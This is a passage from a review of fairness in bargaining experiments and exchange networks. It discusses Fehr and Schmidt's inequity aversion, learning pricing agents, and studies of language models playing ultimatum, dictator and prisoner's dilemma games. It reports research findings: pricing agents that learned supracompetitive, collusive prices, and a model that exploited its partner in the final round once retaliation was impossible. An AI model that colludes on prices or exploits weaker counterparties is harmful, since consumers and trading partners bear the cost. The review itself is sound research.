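A proposer who has a β below 0.5 and knows that the responder's α is 1 offers 8 points. Some proposers offer more than the responder's limit because their β is above 0.5 and they prefer an even split whatever the limit is. Others don't know the responder's α and offer extra to reduce the risk of rejection. Fehr and Schmidt illustrate this with an assumed population, and the table shows their example converted to 24 points. The last column is for a proposer who cares only about their own payoff.

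| Responder's α | Share of responders | Smallest offer they accept | Chance that a responder accepts this offer | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | just over 0 | 30% | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 6 | 60% | 10.8 |
| 1 | 30% | 8 | 90% | 14.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 10.7 | 100% | 13.3 |

The best offer for a completely selfish proposer is 8 points. That proposer keeps 16, which is only 36 percent on the index of power use, so an observer might easily mistake the proposer's selfishness for a moderate sense of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt chose the population to match the ultimatum results, so this match is no evidence for the theory. Testing the theory requires checking whether the same population also fits the results of games with different rules.

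### Why a fair-minded A still outbids C

A market in which one side takes everything is the hardest case for a theory of fairness. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two-person bargaining with a market of this kind in four countries. In the market, nine proposers each made an offer to the same responder, who could accept or refuse the highest one. The other eight proposers earned nothing. After five or six periods, proposers in every country were offering almost the whole sum. Subjects who bargained in pairs split the sum much more evenly.

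Fehr and Schmidt show that their theory predicts this even if every proposer hates inequality. With more than two people, they average a person's leads and shortfalls over all the others, so each comparison gets half weight in the line A–B–C. The next table compares an A with α = 1 and β = 0.25 in an ultimatum game against B and in the line, where C is ready to trade with B if A does not.

| A's share of 24 points | A's utility in the ultimatum game | A's utility in the line |
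|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −12 | −4.5 |
| 1 | −21 | −10.1 |
| No trade for A | 0 | −12 |

In the ultimatum game, A refuses anything below 8 points because a refusal leaves both sides equal. In the line, if A drops out, B and C divide the 24 points. A then has nothing and is behind both of them, which gives A a utility of −12 however they divide the points. Even a trade that leaves A with one point is better, so A outbids C down to the last point, and C does the same to A.

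A's preferences are the same in both columns, and only A's ability to prevent the inequality has changed. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant if and only if no competitor can punish the monopolist by destroying part of the gains. This explains how a population that shares nearly evenly in pairs can bid away nearly everything in a market.

Fehr and Schmidt illustrate how much depends on this condition by imagining a market in which the chosen proposer can cancel the deal afterwards, leaving everyone with nothing. In the line, the A in the table would cancel any deal that gave A less than about 6.4 points. If C would do the same and B knows it, an offer of 20 points is useless to B, because whoever made it would cancel the deal. B can count on 17.6 points at most, and the index of power use stays at 51 percent despite the competition. Rice's subjects had a similar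 option, since they could break their agreements.

Fehr and Schmidt think the same principle explains why employers pay more than the lowest wage a job seeker would take. In their account, workers competing for a job can't refuse a low wage as a group, but the one who gets the job can respond by working less hard. In experiments of this kind, employers offered substantial wages that did not fall over time, and better-paid workers made more effort. Similarly, a farmer who decides how carefully to sort the apples can respond to a wholesaler's low price by taking less care, whether or not another farmer is waiting to sell.

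Refusals could also protect A and C if both refused. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere studied a variant of the market in which one proposer makes an offer to five responders and trades with one of those who accept. By Fehr and Schmidt's calculation, an offer above zero can hold only if every responder would turn down less. In the population they assume, the chance that at least one of five responders has an α of zero is 83 percent, and one such responder is enough to make the others' refusals ineffective. In the fifth and last period of the experiment, 71 percent of the responders were ready to accept an offer of zero. In the line, only A and C need to refuse, but the chance that at least one of them has an α of zero is still 51 percent.

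### Whether B would hold back

The argument so far concerns A and C, who give everything away. But restraint would have to come from B, and in the market studied by Roth and colleagues, the responder, who was in B's position, had little chance to show it. The responder could accept the highest offer or refuse to trade, but could not choose a lower offer out of fairness.

In the line, B can, but the theory predicts that B will do so less often than in a two-person game. If B gives A one more point, B's lead over A shrinks by two points, but B's lead over C, who has nothing, shrinks by only one. The average reduction is 1.5 points, so B gives only if 1.5β is greater than 1, which means β must be greater than two thirds. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6 and that nobody has a higher one. Those 40 percent would split evenly with a single partner but would not hold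 back at all in the line.

This is because B can do nothing for C within the round, so a B who is bothered that C gets nothing finds less satisfaction in being kind to A. But if B compares itself only with its trading partner, the turning point stays at 0.5, and 40 percent of people would insist on even trades. The prediction therefore depends on whom B compares itself with, which Fehr and Schmidt treat as an empirical question.

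The proposers in Güth, Marchand and Rulliere's experiment were in a position like B's and set the terms themselves. By the last period they offered 15 percent on average, although the average responder would have accepted less than 5 percent. A proposer who offers 15 percent of a 24-point pool keeps 20.4 points, for an index of 76 percent. The remaining gap does not necessarily reflect kindness, because the proposers had not learned what responders would accept, and their offers were still falling when the session ended.

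### Comparison with the average

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a similar theory at about the same time, in which people compare their payoff with the group average instead of with each other person's payoff. With two people the average is half the pool, so an even split is the standard in both theories. In the line the average is 8 points, so an A who gets 8 while B gets 16 and C gets nothing is not bothered by the inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory the same A is unhappy about being behind B and slightly unhappy about being ahead of C, and values the 8 points at only 3.

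The theories also differ on small departures from equality. Bolton and Ockenfels assume that a tiny departure causes practically no discomfort. Fehr and Schmidt object that a dictator who wants more money would then never give exactly half. But many dictators do. Fehr and Schmidt's own formula has the opposite fault, because it allows a dictator to give only half or nothing. In the study by Forsythe and his co-workers, about 60 percent of dictators gave some other amount.

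They suggest fixing the formula by making discomfort grow faster as the lead gets larger. A dictator might then take the first few points without much regret and stop at 16. Jasso's justice formula works the opposite way, with each further point adding less to B's sense of being overpaid. The two can be reconciled if B stops because of the partner's shrinking share, which in Jasso's formula does seem worse to B with every point.

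### The line A–B–C in the laboratory

Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005), in *Bargaining and Network Structure*, tested an economic theory of networks on the line A–B–C. Their 105 subjects, mostly students in Barcelona, took part in 15 sessions of seven. In each session, three people formed the line and four formed a second network in which everyone could find a partner. The two people at the ends of the line made the first offers on how to divide 2,500 units. If no pair agreed, the person in the middle made the next offer, and the sum shrank by 100 with each round. Anyone left without a trade received 200.

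After four periods, the experimenters joined the two networks with one new link. In some sessions the link gave the person in the middle of the line a third possible partner, and in others it gave one of the outer people a second one. The theory predicts that the middle person earns 2,300 units both before and after either change. The table shows what middle people earned in trades they agreed on in the first round. It also converts these earnings to the index of power use, where 0 means 1,250 units (an even split) and 1 means 2,300.

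| Who got the new link | Second network | Periods 1–4 | Index | Periods 5–10 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle person | All four possible links | 1,569 | 30% | 1,974 | 69% |
| Middle person | Three links | 1,443 | 18% | 1,924 | 64% |
| Outer person | All four possible links | 1,403 | 15% | 1,482 | 22% |
| Outer person | Three links | 1,533 | 27% | 1,661 | 39% |

People in the middle did not turn down better terms to be fair, though an average over the first four periods would suggest much restraint. When the offers they received differed, nobody chose the lower one in the first round. They earned less than predicted because the outer people were slow to raise their offers and because they accepted what they got instead of holding out. Where the middle person received the new link, the outer people's offers kept rising, and in the last periods the middle people's earnings began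 to approach 2,300. Subjects changed positions between periods and did not know who held which one, so they could not develop loyalty to a partner.

Comparison with the nine-proposer market helps explain the slow bidding. If bids were spread evenly between 12 and 23 of 24 points, the highest of nine would average about 22 and the highest of two about 19. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that two bidders are eventually enough to drive bids up, but it does not predict how long this takes.

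In theory, giving an outer person a second partner should not have mattered to the middle person, because the combined network still had four people competing for three partners. It mattered because, as Charness and colleagues found, the people competing for that second partner did not raise their offers as far as the theory predicts. The outer person could win the new partner with a fairly low offer and had less need to compete for the middle person, so the other outer person could offer less too. People in weak positions can thus do better because people elsewhere in the network are slow to raise their offers.

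The person in the middle was also less likely to accept a given offer when earlier people in that position had received more. Charness and colleagues interpret this as learning a social norm. But a payoff-maximizing middle person would behave the same way, since high past shares suggest that a better offer may be coming.

Only 10 of 447 possible matches failed to take place. In two of these cases, other people's trades had left a pair without a link between them. The other eight were all between two people who had no one else left to trade with. Eight cases are few, but they fit the theory of inequity aversion, because only in an isolated pair can one person's refusal stop the other from getting ahead.

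### Thirty-six people at once

Most exchange experiments use networks of three to seven people. Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010), in *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, put 36 people into each network and ran 54 games, three for each of 18 combinations of network and rules. Every link was worth $2 to the pair it connected if they agreed on a split within 60 seconds. Each person could close only a limited number of deals, often just one. Subjects saw their neighbors' offers, how many potential partners each neighbor had, how many deals each neighbor could close, and the best offer each neighbor had elsewhere.

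Participants closed 1,271 deals, and 423 of them, about a third, were even splits. On average, the larger share was 14.5 of 24 points, or about 60 percent. Position had clear effects. In networks where everyone could close only one deal, people with more partners got larger shares (a correlation of 0.59), and people whose partners had many alternatives got smaller ones. A higher limit on deals was a disadvantage. People limited to one deal took 57 percent when they traded with people allowed three. Someone who can close several deals has less reason to play partners off against each other.

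Some advantages came from parts of the network that the subjects couldn't see. The experimenters built one network with two sets of three positions that looked identical on the screen. Subjects in one set averaged 35 percent, and their partners could also trade with people who had nobody else to trade with. Subjects in the other set averaged 57 percent. The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain because it comes from a handful of people. It agrees with what Cook and Emerson found in much smaller networks.

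The theory that predicts extreme splits fits the results worst. Chakraborty and colleagues tested Cook and Yamagishi's formal version of Emerson's approach. It predicts that a person who can close only one deal, and who has two or more partners with no other option, will get practically everything, like B in the line. In the networks that suited this test, it predicted at least 30 deals in which one side took about 98 percent or more, but there were only six. Someone got more than 90 percent in only 10 deals.

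Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the many even splits to a dislike of inequality. That is plausible, but even splits are weak evidence for it, because two selfish people in equally good positions should also split evenly. In a preliminary session without limits on deals, 82 percent of the deals were even. Nobody could lose a deal to a rival there, so the network's structure gave neither side an advantage. The scarcity of extreme splits is better evidence that the theory leaves something out, though one minute may have been too short for competing offers to produce extreme splits, and $2 may have been too little to motivate people to compete.

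The money people failed to collect is better evidence that they minded inequality. They missed out on 7.9 percent of what was available. More than half of this, 4.5 percent of the total, was lost because neighbors who could still have made a deal did not agree on a split. The rest was lost because people had paired up in ways that left others without a partner. A simple computer procedure that closed deals at random until no more were possible also collected 92.1 percent. People were better than the procedure at finding partners, but they lost that advantage by refusing terms.

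Refusals became rarer when people knew less about their partners. In part of the preliminary session, each subject paid a cost for every deal that the partner could not see. When the experimenters secretly set all these costs to zero, subjects closed between 93 and 97 percent of the possible deals, compared with 72 to 85 percent when everyone knew there were no costs, and the splits were no more unequal. When costs are hidden, a partner who asks for more may have a higher cost to cover, so subjects have more trouble telling whether the request is greedy. The games with hidden costs came later in the session, though, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

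### Stakes, countries and intentions

Small stakes do not fully explain fair offers in the ultimatum game, because most proposers still offer close to half when the sum is large. Fehr and Schmidt list three comparisons of small and large sums. In Indonesia, Cameron found that 66 percent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent of the sum when it was 40,000 rupiah, and 57 percent did when it was 200,000, about three months' income for them. The proportion fell from 83 to 74 percent when the sum rose from $10 to $100 in the United States, and from 75 to 69 percent when it rose from 60 to 1,500 koruna in Slovakia. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that the size of the sum should make no difference, but the proportion fell in all three comparisons. Proposers may expect fewer people to refuse a quarter of three months' income than a quarter of $10.

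Roth and colleagues found that customs for bargaining in pairs also differ between countries. Responders in Slovenia and the United States refused significantly more often than those in Japan and Israel. In the market, they found no differences between countries that affected what people earned. This strongly supports the claim that preferences stop mattering under competition, because the same four populations differed when a refusal could change the outcome. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004), an analysis of a video experiment in China, deals with responders who turn down offers that favor them. The theory can't explain this behavior, because no one with a β below 1 would reject such an offer.

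A deeper objection is that people react to a partner's intentions as well as to the result. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, some responders knew that a random device had chosen their offer, and others knew that the proposer had. Some refused unequal offers from the device, which is evidence that people dislike inequality itself. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had made the choice. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α therefore changes with the situation. They left intentions out because the leading theory of intentions, by Matthew Rabin, applied only to two people and could not deal with markets.

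In an exchange network, B can reach 20 points by taking the better of two offers, without demanding anything. A may then blame C for outbidding, or blame nobody, and accept 4 points more readily than if B had asked for 20. If so, the same division would provoke fewer refusals in a network than in an ultimatum game, even before competition makes refusals useless.

It is also uncertain whether α and β describe lasting traits of a person. Fehr and Schmidt compared results from different groups of people playing different games, but their theory also implies that a person who refuses 7 points in one game will act on the same dislike of inequality in another. They proposed measuring each person's parameters in one game and using them to predict that person's choices in the next, but thought that a person's aversion to inequality is probably different with a friend than with a stranger in business.

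Lewis and Willer's experiment was close to such a test, since they measured people's preferences with a questionnaire before putting them in a strong position. With one person at the center and three outside, the turning point for β is three quarters, so a B who would gladly share with a single partner should still take whatever the others offer. Prosocial people did use their power, as the theory predicts, but both they and the proselfs stopped far short of the limit, which the theory doesn't explain. Fehr and Schmidt concede that their theory describes only where behavior settles, not how it gets there. They add that early departures from the selfish outcome in markets usually lean toward equality. Fairness may therefore slow the bidding in an exchange network for a while, even if it can't stop it.

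## Which restraints a payoff-maximizing agent would keep

A payoff-maximizing agent would lack even the dislike of inequality that may slow the bidding for B's trade. This suggests a simple argument that AI agents built to maximize payoffs would exploit strong positions more fully than people do. According to this argument, people hold back because of feelings and norms, such agents have neither, and nothing else would restrain the agents.

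### Testing the argument

Feelings and norms only partly explain why people hold back. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, people in the middle of the line earned less than predicted largely because the outer people raised their offers slowly. Replacing the middle person, B, with a ruthless agent would not make the outer people, A and C, bid faster, although such an agent might hold out longer or quote C's offers to A.

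A payoff-maximizing agent has no feelings or norms by definition, but an AI agent may not be a pure payoff maximizer. Its developer may have given it an objective that includes other people's payoffs, or trained it on human writing that contains many norms.

The claim that nothing else would hold such agents back is the weakest of the three, because several human restraints also pay.

| Why B takes less | Does it serve B's long-run payoff? | What would end it for a payoff-maximizing B |
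|---|---|---|
| A may leave | Yes | An equally good partner, or the last round |
| A may retaliate | Yes | An A who can't hurt B, or the last round |
| Others may hear of it | Yes | No future partner sees the terms |
| C may not deliver | Yes, as far as the average payoff justifies it | Evidence that C is reliable |
| B likes A | No | Absent from the start |
| B thinks an even split is right, though A can't respond | No | Absent from the start |
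| B has not found the better deal | No | More trials or faster bidding |

An actor can show the restraint in the last row by missing a better deal, without any calculation or kindness. This matters for AI agents because a program that learns from profit can make the same mistake.

Attachment can also occasionally increase B's payoff, as in the earlier example where A offers 18 points a round to a B who ignores C. A would make that offer to someone known to be loyal, but a payoff-maximizing B might have to bind itself to get it, for example by handing its bidding to a program that A can inspect.

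### When holding back pays

Suppose that B can take 14 of the 24 points in every round. B can also take 20 once, but A will then retaliate, leaving B with 12 in every later round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value to B now of a point in the next round. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. B's two totals are

holding back: 14 / (1 − δ)

taking 20 once: 20 + 12δ / (1 − δ)

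Holding back is at least as good when 14 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 12δ, which gives

δ ≥ 6/8 = 0.75

B gains 6 points at once and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always 0.75, there will be three later rounds on average, so B's expected loss equals the gain.

If A can't retaliate, B can take 20 points in every round. That beats 14 at any discount factor, so even a patient B no longer has a reason for restraint.

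Between these cases, the threshold depends on how many points B gets after A has responded.

| B's points per round afterwards | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.86 |
| 14 or more | no discount factor below 1 is enough |

In the line A–B–C, B can trade with C instead of A. Once C offers 14 points, B has no reason to fear offending A, so structural power removes the threat that would have restrained B. To restrain B, A needs some other source of leverage, such as a favor that C can't replace.

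A also has to notice when B takes an excessive share. If A detects this only half the time, B needs a discount factor of at least 0.86 to hold back. Retaliation must also last long enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, A must keep B at 12 points for at least four rounds, because over three rounds B would lose less than the 6 points it gained.

If everyone knows which round is the last, a payoff-maximizing B will take 14 in each earlier round and 20 in the last. If A expects this and stops cooperating one round earlier, B has reason to take 20 before that, and the same reasoning can remove B's restraint in every round back to the first.

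### Simulated bargainers in networks

Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi supplemented their 1983 laboratory experiment with a computer simulation. Bonacich later wrote a program based on the same setting, in which the user makes one actor's offers and the program makes the rest. If the user plays B and always proposes an even split, the offers B receives should still improve, as long as A and C respond more strongly to exclusion than to success.

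In Peter Burke's 1997 identity model, actors adjust their behavior until their experience matches a standard they hold for themselves, such as being someone who regularly takes part in exchanges. The model doesn't assume that they maximize payoffs. Their exchanges can still produce unequal profits, because A and C have to concede points to avoid missing trades. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a comparison of ten theories, including Burke's, in which the resistance model fitted human results best.

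Economists and computer scientists have worked out where self-interested bargaining should end. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) studies balanced outcomes, in which each pair of partners gains equally over what the two could get elsewhere. For the line A–B–C, this gives B everything. In a line of four, suppose each person in the middle gets x points from a neighbor at the end. A middle person could instead get 24 − x from the other middle person, while an end person has no alternative. Equal gains require

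x − (24 − x) = 24 − x

so x is 16. People in the middle of Borch and Girard's four-person line took 14.1 points in the first trade, about half of the advantage that this solution gives them.

Self-interested bargainers also need time to reach the outcome their positions allow. *Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks* (2012) splits a network into simple pieces and finds that each piece takes time at most proportional to the square of the network's size, so doubling the size can quadruple the time. A session of ten or twenty rounds may end well before people reach that outcome, while programs can exchange thousands of offers in the same time.

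### Learners that become fair without caring about fairness

The simulated bargainers above follow fixed rules. A Q-learning agent instead keeps a table of the total payoff it expects from each action in each situation. After every round, it updates the entry for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × (payoff now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

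It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two agents play a repeated ultimatum game, each seeking only to maximize its own payoff. The proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 percent of the sum, and the responder could set any of these as the minimum to accept. When the agents learned slowly and gave future payoffs heavy weight, most pairs settled on an even split. Shortsighted pairs settled on the low offer. The results were similar when roles were fixed, so proposers weren't sharing to get the same treatment when roles switched.

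With a pool of 24 points, the low offer is 7.2 points. A responder who refuses it gives up 7.2 points now in the hope of getting 12 in later rounds. If the proposer gives in after n refusals, refusing pays when

δⁿ ≥ 7.2/12 = 0.6

At a discount factor of 0.9, the responder can refuse up to four times without a net loss, but at 0.1 it cannot refuse even once. A patient responder can refuse up to fifteen times if the low offer is only 2.4 points, but at most once if it is 10.8. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that nearly all agents were fair when the low offer was 10 percent of the sum, but only about half were when it was 45 percent.

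*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85 percent of offers by such payoff-only agents were fair in a related simulation with a low offer of 30 percent. Fehr and Schmidt counted 71 percent of human offers as near-even, which suggests that people are hardly more generous, although those proposers had no repeated dealings to protect.

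Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximizing accumulated rewards is enough to explain fair acts, but this is too broad. Their responders could always refuse, so the experiment can't explain why dictators share. It also leaves out the competition that gives B its power. Even in their test with a line of 50 agents, each agent played separately with both neighbors, so a deal with one didn't exclude a deal with the other. In the line A–B–C, an A who refuses 7.2 points loses the trade to C.

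### Learners that miss a profitable deviation

Pricing programs appear to hold back in a different way. In 2020, Calvano and co-workers let pairs of Q-learning agents set prices as competing sellers, and the agents learned to charge above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a period, its rival also cut its price, and then both returned to the high level. Calvano and co-workers interpreted this as a learned scheme of rewards and punishments, which would be the same kind of strategic restraint as in the discount-factor example.

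Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and switched off learning before testing them. Average prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When one member of a pair was forced to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both then returned to their earlier pattern.

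But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after the researchers forced the other seller to raise its own. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each rival. A single price cut of the kind Calvano's team had tested was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best response raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by deviating. The agents kept prices high because they had never found the better policy, not because retaliation would have made it unprofitable.

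*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for agents that observe each other's prices. It maps their responses to every pair of prices and finds that a deviation almost always leads to a price cut and then a return to the high price. One of the variants using average prices did not show this pattern. The map covers many more deviations than a single forced cut does, but the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso shows why the pattern is not enough. One also has to calculate whether the best deviation would increase profit.

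In an exchange network, this kind of learning could weaken B. If B is a buyer, and A and C are sellers that have learned not to undercut each other, B gains little from having two possible partners. But the sellers' advantage may not last if B finds a new seller. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had learned with different partners, prices were only 13 percent of the way to the monopoly level, compared with 67 percent in the original pairs.

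### Differences that cut either way

An agent that estimates its partners' limits better than people do can ask for more without risking a refusal. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, a selfish proposer who can't tell responders apart earns at most 14.4 of 24 points on average. A proposer who knew the lowest offer each responder would accept would earn about 18.7. No deal would fail, but responders' average earnings would fall from 7.2 to 5.3 points. Responders who mind inequality least would lose the most, because they would accept offers of almost nothing.

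Programs also don't get tired of haggling. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices and experienced players captured more of the gains. If B is a program, it can wait for A and C to finish bidding. If A is also a program, it can refuse a low offer for just as long, which helps A when B cannot trade with C instead.

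If a company runs many copies of one agent, partners who recognize the shared policy can punish every copy for what one does. Suppose ten copies each take 14 points per round, and if one takes 20, all ten receive 12 from then on. The gain is still 6 points, but the loss is now 20 points in every later round, so a discount factor of about 0.23 is enough to keep each copy at 14. However, all ten copies could take 20 in the same round. They would then gain 60 points instead of 6, and the threshold would return to 0.75, so the shared reputation adds no restraint on a policy that makes every copy take 20 at once.

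If the agents in the weak positions, A and C, run the same policy, they may both learn to refuse bad terms, and B's threat to switch would no longer work. But if that policy always outbids the last offer, they will quickly drive B's share up to 23 points.

Adding other parties' payoffs to an agent's objective may change its behavior less than expected. Suppose B values each of A's points at half of one of its own. When B gives A a point, it loses one unit of value and gains only half a unit, so it still takes 23 of the 24 points, as it would with any weight below one. B would avoid failed deals but not unequal ones. It would hold back if additional points mattered less to someone who already had many. For example, if B values both payoffs at their square roots and gives A's half weight, it takes 19.2 points, and it splits the points evenly only if it gives A's payoff equal weight.

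Zhang and colleagues instead gave their agents a separate reward whenever both sides earned the same. As the weight of this reward increased, fair offers rose from about 85 percent to nearly 100 percent. At intermediate weights, though, responders more often set a low minimum, apparently because a low offer was still better than a failed deal. This was safe as long as the proposer also valued equality, but a proposer who cared only about payoff could exploit such a responder. When agents were rewarded only for equality, responders set the three minimums about equally often, because a refusal left both sides with zero, which also counted as equal.

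### Trained on profit or told to seek it

An agent trained on profit will keep a restraint that raised its profit during training, but it may also keep it after conditions change. Suppose a partner loses its ability to retaliate, so the agent could now take more. A Q-learner that picks at random among three actions in 1 percent of rounds will try any particular one by chance about once in 300 rounds. If its developer has switched off learning and random trials, it may keep the restraint indefinitely.

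*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in most live markets. Developers can instead train an agent in advance, often against itself, and the paper describes self-play as a good way to produce strategies that work against many opponents. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents learned in separate pairs, and their coordination mostly broke down when they were matched with agents they hadn't trained with. An agent that looks restrained toward its training partner may therefore behave differently toward a new one.

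A language model instructed to maximize profit learned mainly from human writing, and its later training may not have rewarded profit. The instruction is only part of the text it receives. The model may keep human habits, such as offering an even split, or apply textbook game theory from the first round. It can also change its behavior when told that A can no longer retaliate, without first trying a larger demand.

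Such a model might bargain hard even without the instruction to maximize profit. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that instruction in an experiment on contracts, and sellers' decisions to invest stayed the same. To find out why a model takes 14 points rather than 20, an experimenter therefore has to vary the instruction and A's ability to retaliate separately. If the model still takes 14 when it is told to maximize profit and A can't retaliate, the threat of retaliation can't be the reason.

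## Language-model agents in bargaining and exchange experiments

Since 2022, researchers have had language models play many of the games that economists designed for people. More recently, they have let models negotiate contracts and sell services to one another. Most of these experiments test how a model treats a single partner, so the evidence on structural power is largely indirect. Models also change quickly, so results for models released before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest.

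### Sharing and refusing

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's Claude models offered between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, compared with an average of 40 percent for people. OpenAI's newest models offered less. In another game, each side demands a share and receives it only if the two demands total no more than the sum. The Claude models asked for 32 to 41 percent. Two players who each ask for 36 percent leave 28 percent unclaimed, so these low demands look more like caution than generosity.

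Fear of refusal can't explain generosity in the dictator game, because the recipient can't refuse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave this game to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In two further versions, which differed by only one word, they told the model to act as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision-maker. The table converts the results to a pool of 24 points and to the index of power use.

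| Dictator | Share given away | Points kept | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 28% | 17.3 | 48% |
| Llama, no persona | 46.4% | 12.9 | 8% |
| Llama, generous | 49.1% | 12.2 | 2% |
| Llama, selfish | 22.1% | 18.7 | 61% |

Without a persona, the model gave away much more than people do. Even the selfish version gave away more than a fifth of the money, whereas a payoff-maximizing dictator would keep everything.

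Models have tended to be less demanding than people when responding to offers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews comparisons of models and people published since 2022 and concludes that the models made more equal offers and refused fewer unfair ones. People often refuse offers of less than about 30 percent of the total. In a study Teo cites (Kitadai et al., 2024), results in the ultimatum game moved away from human behavior and toward the theoretical solution as the models' reasoning ability rose.

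Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, studied Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a newer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model refused unfair offers more often when the researchers induced sadness or disgust in it, as people do. This compares the model with itself in a neutral state, so it doesn't establish that the model refuses as often as people.

Qwen3's other choices suggest how such a model might behave in position B. When it knew the odds, it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff, and it showed little loss aversion. If it were offered 17 points and had a 90 percent chance of getting 20 by asking for more, it would probably ask for 20, while many people would accept the 17. But it strongly preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when the stakes were the same. B seldom knows the chance that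 a partner will give in or that a stranger is honest, so a model like this might stay with a familiar partner for much the same reason as some of Yamagishi's subjects.

A model in a strong position may also meet more resistance from people than a person would. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge how appropriate decisions were. Participants rated divisions in the dictator game as less appropriate when a language model had made them on somebody's behalf, and rated rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game as more appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people demanded a higher minimum when a model made the offer. A model that makes low offers may therefore lose deals that a person would have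 closed.

### Cooperation and the last round

Affonso's comparison includes the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. They play ten rounds and know which one is the last.

| Player | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
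| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% |
| People | about 37% in single-round games | 10–20% |

Gemini 3 Pro exploited its partner more once the partner could no longer retaliate, like a B who takes 14 points from A in earlier rounds and 20 in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even when its partner could no longer respond. Affonso suggests that the model valued cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have reasoned backward from the last round.

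The figure of 56.9 percent is also hard to interpret because Claude Opus 4.6 mostly copied its partner. It cooperated 93 percent of the time after the partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after the partner had defected. If about three fifths of its partners cooperated in round 9, copying alone would produce 57 percent in round 10. Its overall rate therefore depends on how often its partners cooperate. A model that starts by cooperating and then follows these rates would cooperate in about 94 percent of rounds with a partner who always cooperates, but only 14 percent with one who never does.

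Cooperation also varied widely between model versions. It fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8 to 57 percent among Google's Flash models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, so OpenAI's decline may not extend to its larger models. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination with the largest models, so the figure for each of those models is imprecise.

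Models that cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. In matches between models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the sum. A model that usually cooperates may therefore still bargain hard in position B of an exchange network.

### Exchange among equals

Two studies of 2024 models more closely resemble the sociologists' experiments. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory with Large Language Model*, tested whether agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would behave as George Homans proposed people do, for example by repeating what has brought them rewards and getting angry when they receive less than they expected. Each of three agents produced a different good and needed the other two, because one unit of each was worth 9 points together and three units of the same good only 3. The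 agents negotiated, then decided separately what to send, so they could break their promises.

The agents largely behaved as Homans would have expected. They accepted 70 percent of proposals when a good was scarce and 23 percent when they had plenty of it. A minor breach of promise reduced later trade by a third, and a severe one reduced it by 97 percent. Agents broke more promises toward the end of the ten rounds, as one would expect if they had been keeping them to protect future trade.

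However, Wang and colleagues gave each agent a score for how much it liked the others, which rose after fair exchanges and fell after broken promises, so the response to cheating was partly built in. The agents also had equal resources, and trading with one partner made trading with the other more valuable. That is almost the opposite of a negatively connected network, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would exploit a partner who has no one else to trade with.

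*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a three-player trading game. Players started with chips of several colors, whose values differed from player to player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. For that turn, the proposer had two possible partners for one trade, like B in the line, but those partners could not outbid each other.

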